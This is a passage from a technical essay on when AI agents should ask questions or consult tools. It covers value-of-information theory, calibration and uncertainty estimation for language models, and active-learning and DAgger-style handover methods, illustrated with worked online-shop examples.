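If the specialist charged nothing, asking would never lower the agent's expected result. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for any agent that maximises expected utility, its probability-weighted average score. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

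An agent that acts without the answer must choose one action to cover every answer it might have received. An agent that waits can choose a separate action for each. It could still choose the original action every time, so it can't expect to do worse. In symbols, let f(a, e) be the probability of answer e multiplied by the average score of action a when the answer is e. Then

Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e)

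The left side is the value of choosing after getting the answer, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal when the same action is best whatever the answer is, so information that can't change the agent's choice has no value.

The proof depends on assumptions that Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that getting the information doesn't change the situation. His example is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and knows it is dry because he lit it to check. A coding agent that tests a deletion script on a live database makes the same mistake.

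Good also assumed a theory in which an action matters only through its consequences. The theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action reveals about the world. Skyrms illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with $1,000 in an open box. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the $1,000. An evidential reasoner leaves the $1,000, since doing so is a sign that the million is there. But this reasoner would refuse a free look inside the closed box, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and being someone who takes both is a sign that the closed box is empty. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz goes further and calls Good's conclusion false in general.

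For language models, the most doubtful assumption is that the agent will interpret the answer correctly and act on it sensibly. Suppose the support agent is 80% confident and consults a source that is right 60% of the time. A sensible agent would keep its own answer when the two disagree and lose nothing. If the agent always deferred to the source, its average score would fall from 0 to −1, even if the source were free.

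*ToolGate* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) measured how often tools helped and harmed an agent that answers questions about images. The agent could use tools to read text, detect objects or crop a picture. The researchers asked for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. A call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The other 78.3% did neither, though some may have helped later.

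Even a perfect reasoner would sometimes abandon a right answer because of a bad reading, so not all of the 9.9% reflects poor judgement. But the net improvement was only 1.9 percentage points per call. At the shop's stakes, that would be worth about 0.1 points, far less than the specialist's price.

A controlled test gives clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Liu and colleagues showed the model pictures in which an object was certainly present, along with an invented tool report. The model's average probability that the object was visible was 0.99 when the report listed it as present and 0.14 when the report listed it as absent. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the picture raised the second figure only to 0.46. An agent this easily misled should consult unreliable tools less often than a person who would notice their errors.

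### Other reasons the right rate differs

Two agents with equal confidence should still seek information at different rates if their costs, stakes or sources differ. If the agent will follow an answer that is right with probability r, it should ask when p, its confidence in its own answer, is below r − cost / (gain if right + loss if wrong). The table changes one feature of the shop example at a time.

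| Change | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Asking costs 0.05 instead of 0.5 | 0.99 |
| A wrong answer costs 49 instead of 4 | 0.99 |
| The specialist is right 90% of the time | 0.80 |
| The specialist is always right, but the agent misapplies one answer in ten | 0.80 |

An agent whose answers trigger automatic refunds should ask more often than an employee whose mistakes a manager can catch. If the agent is worse than the employee at using what it finds, it should ask less often than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

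The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a necessary detail from agents' instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the task. They argue that the value remaining at time t is at most

value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depended on the missing detail)

because the agent can't take those actions back. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-use tasks, they scored the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed. When the missing detail was the goal, that chance was 0.40 if the agent never received it and 0.78 if it arrived 10% of the way through. At 30% the figure was down to 0.50, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Details about which data to use lost their value more slowly.

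The goal result is based on only 18 task-model pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair software, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for agents that never learned it. So how quickly an answer loses value depends on how much work the agent would have to undo.

### Reducing uncertainty and improving a decision

An agent could instead ask whichever question reduces its uncertainty most. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the information an experiment provides by the expected fall in entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The textbook chapter *Changes in utility as information* presents Lindley's measure as a way to capture "generic learning", which suits scientists who collect data for many future decisions. An agent with one decision to make needs to know whether the information will improve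 that decision.

Suppose the support agent doesn't know whether a customer prefers a formal or an informal greeting. The two are equally likely, and a wrong guess lowers the score by 0.02 points. The agent is also 90% sure which of two models the customer owns, and answering for the wrong model would score −4 instead of 1. Asking about the greeting removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while asking about the model removes 0.47 bits. But asking about the greeting raises the expected score by only 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 points, while asking about the model raises it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. An agent that maximised information would therefore ask about the greeting, even though asking about the model improves the expected score 50 times as much.

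The example adapts a proof by Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, that the most informative question can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one. Tuisov also identifies a case in which the expected fall in entropy equals the value of information. This happens when the agent's task is to state probabilities and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Pretraining scores language models this way, but an agent that has to book a flight or quote a dose isn't scored on the probabilities it states.

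Information gain can still rule questions out. If the worst possible loss is L, Tuisov proves that

value of information ≤ L × √(information gain / 2)

with information measured in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. In the shop, L is 5, the distance between the best and worst scores. A question that would yield less than 0.02 nats can't be worth the half point it costs, so the agent can skip it without working out its exact value. The bound doesn't work in reverse, as the greeting question shows.

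### Looking further than one question

The calculations so far assume that the agent will act as soon as it has one answer. In reality it can ask again, and the value of its position at any moment is the larger of two amounts:

- the value of acting now
- the value of the best question, which is the average value of the positions its answers would lead to, minus its cost

After each answer, the agent must again choose whether to ask another question or act, so finding an exact solution requires considering every sequence of questions and answers. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of possible questions. Most systems therefore use one-step lookahead, also called myopic analysis, which evaluates each question as if it were the last.

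One-step lookahead fails when facts are useful only together. Suppose a customer asks whether an appliance will work abroad. The appliance may run on 120 or 230 volts and the country may supply either, with all four combinations equally likely. The appliance will work only if the two match. The agent can look up each voltage, losing 0.2 points per lookup. Learning only one voltage leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so one-step lookahead values each lookup at zero, and the agent guesses, scoring −1.5 on average. If it looked up both, it would be right and score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives the same example in abstract form, with two random bits and a third that shows whether they differ.

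When an agent starts with a firm opinion, one contrary sign may not be enough to change its answer, but three might be. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) therefore points out that the value of information need not show diminishing returns. When each new observation does help less than the one before, choosing the best next observation each time is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. An agent that seeks information to improve a decision has no such guarantee.

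Heckerman and colleagues propose a partial remedy for cases where no single fact is worth its cost. Their method ranks the facts by individual net value, then values the top two as a bundle, then the top three, and so on. If any bundle is worth its cost, the agent obtains the top fact and repeats the calculation. For the appliance, the bundle of both voltages gains 2.1 points over guessing, so the agent would begin looking them up. The method checks only one bundle of each size, so it can still miss a useful combination further down the ranking.

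In practice, one-step lookahead does more harm in some tasks than in others. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which one-step lookahead didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. It is likely to do worse in tasks where one search only reveals what to search for next.

### The cost of deciding whether to ask

Working out the value of a question also takes time and computing power. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's theory of rational metareasoning addresses this problem by treating each step of thinking as an action with a cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the eventual decision, minus the cost of that computation and any that follow. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

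An agent that applies the theory without limit defeats its purpose, because finding the best sequence of computations is intractable and trying to find it would use more effort than the result could justify. In the shop example, asking in the right half of cases gains 0.55 points per case, and asking every time, which needs no deliberation, gains 0.35. Deciding case by case is therefore worth at most 0.20 points per case. If the agent lost more than that by deliberating, it would do better to ask every time.

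Approximate estimates of the value of information can be good enough. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, wrote a program for the board game Othello that used one-step lookahead to choose which moves to examine. Although they showed that the one-step assumption doesn't hold in general, the program soundly beat a standard search method that used the same evaluation of positions, while examining far fewer positions. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, similarly found that cruder estimates of the value of information saved considerable computation with little loss in the quality of the final decisions.

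### Language models that compute the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models apply the rule in conversation, using one-step lookahead. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model states a probability for each thing the user might want or each condition the patient might have.
2. It takes a small set of candidate questions with fixed possible answers, such as yes and no.
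3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and revises its probabilities as if it had received that answer.
4. The program computes the value of each question and subtracts the cost of asking. If the best result is positive, the model asks that question and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks. Two were guessing games in which the model had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the other two, the model had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and shop for products using requests from which the researchers had removed details. The competing methods were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

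The researchers report that the procedure, without any tuning, matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The combined results of the two guessing games with Gemini show where it did well and where it did badly.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
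| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost, the best alternative was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate beliefs should on average do at least that well, because it asks only when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost. Gemini did worse, so unless this was chance, its estimates of how much its questions would help were too high. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, always asking 20 questions also scored slightly higher than the procedure, at 14.40 against 14.14.

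The comparison with confidence thresholds somewhat favors the procedure, because each threshold had to serve both guessing games even though a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal and so justified more questions. Separate thresholds would have been harder to beat. In one pair of games described in the paper, a 90% threshold kept the model asking about an animal until question 17, although it had the right answer by question 8. The same threshold stopped a medical conversation at question 9 with the wrong diagnosis. The procedure stopped earlier on the animal and continued to the right diagnosis. The scores account for the user's time but not for the extra model calls needed to simulate answers.

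The designer sets the payoffs and the penalty for asking a question, but the model supplies the probabilities. Dong and colleagues found that these probabilities matched actual accuracy reasonably well for animals and less well for diseases. A model that is almost certain of a wrong diagnosis will compute a low value for the question that would have corrected it.

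## How an agent can estimate what it does not know

The shop example assumed that the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. But the probabilities a language model assigns to words don't directly give its chance of being wrong. Researchers therefore estimate that chance from those probabilities, the model's stated confidence, how much its answers vary, or its internal activity.

### Scoring a confidence signal

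The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The boastful agent from the first section has all its answers in the top bin, with 97.8% average confidence and 70% accuracy, so its ECE is 0.278. The flat and sorting agents both score a perfect 0.

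The AUC from the first section, which many papers call AUROC, can be written with s⁺ for the confidence of a random right answer and s⁻ for that of a random wrong one:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

A model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. If the shop's agent did this, it would report 83% for every case and, like the flat agent, could only ask in every case or in none. With a half-point deduction for asking, it would always ask and gain 0.35 points per case, while an agent that could tell its cases apart would gain 0.55. With a full-point deduction, it would never ask and gain nothing, while the agent that could tell its cases apart would gain 0.3.

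The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It reflects both qualities. The sorting agent scores 0.12, the flat agent 0.21 and the boastful agent 0.27, even though the boastful agent has an AUROC of 1.

### Word probabilities

A model gives a probability to each token it writes, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Because longer answers have smaller products, researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. The estimate needs no extra computation, but some companies don't reveal the probabilities.

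The main weakness of estimating a model's uncertainty from its output probabilities is that they depend on the wording of an answer as well as its meaning. A model that is certain about the capital of France may still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

Researchers at Anthropic found two ways around this problem in an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The first was to give models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. The largest models were well calibrated on these questions. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. They used the probability the model assigned to "True" as its confidence. Most of the models had only been pretrained. Training on human feedback distorted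 the probabilities, but a simple rescaling corrected much of the distortion.

Reasoning can change how the probability of a model's answer relates to its accuracy. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a more probable final answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on. An agent that used this model and looked up only its less probable answers would therefore check the wrong ones when reasoning was on.

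### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is, which works with any model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34% confidence but were right less than 10% of the time.

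People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The paper's simplest explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it doesn't change enough with difficulty. An agent with this bias would seek too little information on hard questions and too much on easy ones. Reasoning models were better calibrated in the age-at-death test, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models.

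ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 four-option questions. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but since the Brier score also rewards being right, this may partly reflect greater knowledge.

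Newer models may also be more consistent. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models judged whether a text was faithful to its source, and the verdicts of the latest proprietary models fit their stated confidence better than those of earlier models. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

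An agent may estimate its uncertainty better by rating something other than its confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had twelve models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their effort, ability and several other qualities from 1 to 10. The best rating for each model beat stated confidence by about 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC on average, though choosing the best of several ratings afterwards overstates the gain. Effort was most often the best rating. It worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on recall questions.

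### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently when asked again. Semantic entropy uses this fact while ignoring differences of wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and use a language model to group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The measure is then

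semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × log P(meaning)

In the simplest version, P(meaning) is the share of answers in the group. Suppose a customer asks how long a kettle's warranty lasts, and the shop's agent drafts ten differently worded answers. Six mean two years, three mean one year and one means five years. The entropy in bits is

0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30

For a question about the kettle's voltage, ten differently worded drafts all mean 230 volts, so the entropy is 0. A measure that treated each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits for both questions.

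Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models date from 2023. Semantic entropy requires ten answers per question and can group them incorrectly. In one case, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made the model appear uncertain when it was not.

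A related method rewords the question and checks whether the answers agree. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an algebra problem that Qwen3-8B solved correctly. Given seven rewordings, the model chose the right option twice and the same wrong option three times, and gave no usable answer twice. Only 4 of the 21 possible pairs of answers agreed, so the original success was fragile.

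### Ensembles and probes

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Where the data settle a question, the members should agree, and where the data leave it open, they may not. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

If two members each give heads a 50% chance, their disagreement is zero, as for the fair coin in the first section. If one is certain of heads and the other of tails, their disagreement is one bit, as for the trick coin. Training several large language models is expensive, so researchers often compare existing ones instead. Members trained on the same text can share its mistakes.

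A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether the model's answer is right. Researchers also train probes to predict whether a model needs a tool. Probes can pick up information that the model's own reports leave out. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites a study in which a probe scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the same model's own reports scored 0.74. But a probe needs access to the model's internals and to answers already marked right or wrong.

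Kadavath and colleagues trained whole models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, one model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the model was given a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although its training had included no such articles. An agent could use a signal like this to decide when it has searched enough.

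### When new knowledge leaves confidence behind

Developers often fine-tune a model on new facts, such as a shop's latest catalogue, so that it has less to look up. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), Fu, Wu and colleagues tested what this does to the model's judgement of its own knowledge. "Feeling of knowing" is a term from psychology, which the paper uses only for a measurable judgement. The researchers ask the model whether it can answer a question correctly and compute

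J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then compare J with whether the model's answer is right.

After ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, all seven models tested answered more questions correctly, but the AUROC of J fell in six. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than chance. Further training on which questions the model could now answer raised the AUROC to 0.79 and kept almost all the new accuracy.

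One possible reason is that the two abilities depend on different parts of the network. Fu and colleagues corrupted the model's internal activity and restored it layer by layer. The yes-or-no judgement recovered most strongly when they restored layers about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier research had traced factual associations to about one-third. Training can therefore change the facts without changing the judgement to match.

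Their remedy has three stages:

1. The model answers each training question 32 times. Where an answer is wrong, the researchers replace only the wrong words, for example changing "Charlotte Brontë" to "Jane Austen" as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. They train the model on the words of the answer and leave the rest of its sentence alone. This is on-policy training, meaning that the text comes from the model itself. They save copies of the model as its knowledge grows.
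2. They freeze the copies and train a separate add-on to predict which questions each copy can answer. The correct judgement may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so the add-on can't succeed by memorising one label per question.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model reasons briefly, judges whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. It earns 2 points for correctly answering a question within its knowledge and 0.5 for a valid explanation when a question is beyond it. It loses 1 point for declining a question it could have answered and 2 for a wrong answer to one it couldn't.

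In the main test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Model | Accuracy on new questions | AUROC of J |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 0.688 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.519 |
| Stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 |
| All three stages | 69.2% | 0.809 |

Ordinary fine-tuning used a learning rate five times that of stage 1, so the on-policy method may not explain the whole difference between them. The gain from stage 2 is clearer evidence, because both versions contain the same new facts. Even after all three stages, the model judged it could answer 43% of the questions it then got wrong, down from 68% before training.

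The procedure's advantage is that it keeps up as the model learns new facts. On the original model, before any facts were added, the existing method EliCal already reached an AUROC of 0.81, although it lowered accuracy to 62%. When the researchers added facts in three rounds and kept the first round's add-on, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and the model came to classify 75% of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer. Retraining the add-on each round kept AUROC at 0.80 and cut that share to 20%.

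The tests covered short factual questions. Training the judgement had no effect on the older LLaMA-2 models, which stayed at chance. Still, a developer who teaches an agent new facts should recheck its confidence threshold for searching, since the old one may no longer trigger searches when they are needed.

### Errors the model never doubts

A model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it, so agreement between samples can't distinguish that kind of error from a right answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if fifteen further samples all have the same meaning as it. On science questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46 for self-consistent ones. A probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.92 to 0.79. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between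 samples, but about as many self-consistent ones.

In all ten tests in Althoubi's comparison, turning reasoning on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a mathematics test, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But that model also made fewer errors overall, so agreement between its answers was misleading on fewer problems.

A second model can help because it often makes different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B. Adding a probe of a second model's internal activity raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.79 to 0.87. Some of this benefit comes from the second model having more knowledge. When the second model was ten times larger than the first and from the same family, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's internal activity.

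### Unfamiliar questions

A learned signal may fail on questions unlike those it learned from. When Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict its own success on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.86 on trivia, 0.69 on programming and 0.61 on completing stories. Including examples of those tasks in training raised the last two scores to 0.88 and 0.85. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model was good at telling which questions it would get right (AUROC 0.93), but its confidence was badly calibrated and mostly too low. An agent that relied on that confidence would use a calculator for sums it could do unaided.

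Semantic entropy avoids part of this problem because it doesn't learn from marked answers. Combining signals doesn't solve it. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on one mathematics test, and it gave no improvement on other tests. A small sample from the new setting can help more. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) applied a model that predicts correctness to a new set of questions. Rescaling its confidence on 5% of them made it as well calibrated as a model trained on the new set.

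### Uncertainty about what the user means

When an agent estimates its confidence in an answer, it usually assumes one reading of the question. Suppose a customer asks which filter fits their vacuum cleaner. The agent is 80% sure which of two models they own, and 98% sure which filter fits that model. If the models take different filters, the chance that its answer is right for the customer is 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78%. Given the stakes for the shop, the agent should answer immediately if it is 98% sure, but at 78% it should first ask which model the customer owns.

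Repeated sampling can miss this doubt. If the agent assumes the more popular model in every draft, all ten will agree. If the drafts divide between the two models, semantic entropy will be high, but the agent can't tell from it whether to search the catalogue or ask the customer. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the two sources of uncertainty. An agent would have to estimate them separately, for example by listing the possible readings of the request before it drafts any answers.

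### Does a model know its own errors best?

Because pretraining teaches a model to imitate human text, the model may have learned which questions people find hard, or how sure a certain kind of person sounds. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three 2024 models to answer as an expert, as a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence shifted to match stereotypes while their accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that they were partly copying how such people are expected to sound.

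Other signals track how hard a problem is for models in general. Bao and colleagues measured this difficulty as the share of other models that failed a problem. Even among problems a model solved, its answers varied more on those that other models found hard, with correlations of 0.44 for semantic entropy and 0.49 for rewording. An agent that used these signals could seek help with a problem it can already solve, just because similar models fail on it. Difficulty for models only partly matches difficulty for humans, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 on two sets of competition mathematics.

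If a model has private knowledge of its own limits, it should predict its own errors better than another model can. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size but different training data, using questions that only one of them could answer. Each model estimated its chance of answering correctly about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it could answer than on those only the other could.

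Xiao and colleagues found that models had no such advantage in predicting their own correctness. Llama-3-70B, trained to predict which exam questions it would get right, was correct 77.6% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict Llama's results, was correct 78.2% of the time. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done as well. Their other results are stronger. A small model trained on the records of eight models predicted Gemma-3-27B's errors better than one trained on Gemma's record alone, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.81.

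*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe of one predicts the other's errors well without any private information. The researchers therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, probes of a model's own activity beat probes of the other model by about 5% in all nine factual comparisons, but had no advantage in mathematics. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a check with a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same trends.

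Models' signals thus seem to carry a little information about which facts each particular model has learned, but they mostly reflect difficulty shared across models. All the probes were also much less accurate on the questions where models differed. This matters for an agent that learned by imitation, because it most needs to seek information differently from its demonstrator on questions where their abilities differ. On those questions, using a log of the agent's own right and wrong answers to train or correct a signal is likely to help a developer more than asking the agent how confident it is.

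## Active learning: letting the learner choose its questions

In active learning, a program learning to make predictions chooses which examples a person should label. It has no record of someone else's questions to copy, so it has to choose based on its own uncertainty. Researchers worked on this problem long before anyone built an assistant on a language model.

### Asking about the least certain case

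The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, is to ask about the example whose label has the highest entropy. With two possible labels, that is the example whose probability is closest to 0.5. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) used the rule to train programs to recognise news headlines on a given subject, such as savings bonds. If only one headline in 1,000 is on the subject, a person who labels 500 random headlines will usually find none. The program started with three headlines on the subject, then chose four more to label in each of 249 rounds. In the best case, uncertainty sampling cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 500.

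Lewis and Gale also describe an alternative, query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky had proposed. The learner draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels so far, and asks for an example's label only if they disagree on it. If a fraction p of all the classifiers that fit would label an example positive, the learner asks for its label with probability 2p(1 − p).

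Freund and colleagues proved that the error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples seen, while the number of questions grows with the logarithm of m. Each tenfold cut in error therefore takes ten times as many examples but only a fixed number of extra questions. The proof assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, that some classifier labels every example correctly, and that the learner can draw at random from the classifiers that fit the labels so far. Lewis and Gale considered all three assumptions doubtful in real tasks.

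### Doubt that an answer can remove

Uncertainty sampling can waste questions on pure chance, because a fair coin always has maximum entropy. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced a rule called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, that avoids this. It scores an example x by the mutual information between its label y and the model's parameters θ, meaning how much the label is expected to reveal about the parameters:

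BALD(x) = H(y | x) − average over θ of H(y | x, θ)

This is the disagreement formula for ensembles from the previous section, where H is entropy and each possible parameter setting is a member weighted by its current probability. A coin known to be fair therefore scores zero.

BALD can still choose questions whose answers nobody needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) therefore proposed expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The designer specifies which cases x* the model will have to predict, and the score is the expected fall in uncertainty about their labels y*:

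EPIG(x) = average over x* of [H(y* | x*) − average over y of H(y* | x*, x, y)]

Suppose the online shop's agent can get one of three questions answered to improve its future predictions. The first is whether a customer returning a kettle will want a refund or a replacement, and the agent already knows that customers split evenly between the two. The other two questions are about fixed facts the agent hasn't learned, one about the toaster and one about the filter. Nobody will ask about the toaster again, but one in ten future questions will depend on the fact about the filter.

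| Question | Agent's probabilities | Entropy (bits) | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the next customer returning a kettle want a refund? | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Does a discontinued toaster run on 230 volts? | 60/40 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Does the standard filter fit the new vacuum cleaner? | 75/25 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Uncertainty sampling chooses the kettle question, whose answer is a coin flip. BALD chooses the toaster question and EPIG the filter question. But EPIG measures information in bits and doesn't account for stakes, so it would treat a mistake about a filter the same as a mistake about a dangerous voltage.

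*When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to a pretrained network that uses labelled examples in its input to make predictions about tables of data. The method adds each possible answer to those examples and measures how much the network's other predictions change, so it needs no retraining. Language models also learn from examples in a prompt, so a developer could try the same calculation with one, though the result would depend on how sensibly its probabilities responded to the added answers. The value-of-information procedure that Dong and colleagues tested on language models also simulates answers, but it scores them by their effect on a single decision.

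### Learners that call their demonstrator

Active learning can also repair a weakness of behaviour cloning. A driving agent trained by cloning may drift towards the kerb and reach a position its demonstrator was never in, so it has no example of how to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) addressed this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far.

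DAgger has the expert label every situation the learner encounters, whether or not the learner is unsure. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) point out that this exhausts a human expert, who also can't steer well while someone else controls the car. Their version, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When it predicts a larger difference, the expert takes over, and only those situations are added to the training data. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer expert labels than DAgger and drove more laps without crashing.

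EnsembleDAgger, which Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) developed, trains several networks on the same demonstrations. The learner may act only if two conditions hold:

- its average action is close to the expert's
- the variance among the networks' actions is below a threshold

The second condition matters because a learner can agree with the expert by chance in a situation it knows nothing about. Menda and colleagues also reason that experts avoid danger, so situations unlike the demonstrations are more likely to be dangerous. But checking the first condition requires the expert's action, so the method was not designed to save the expert's time.

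Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added an estimate of whether the robot will succeed. The robot hands over control when

novelty > δ or risk > β

Novelty is the variance among the actions an ensemble proposes. Risk is one minus the estimated probability that the robot will complete the task, with later success counting for less. The robot takes back control once its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk falls below a stricter threshold.

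The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a robot arm picking up a ring and placing it over a cylinder. All the robots started with 30 demonstrations, and the one trained by behavior cloning received extra demonstrations to make up for the help the others got. In HG-DAgger, a person watches constantly and decides when to step in. The table gives the average number of interventions and human actions per successful training episode.

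| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
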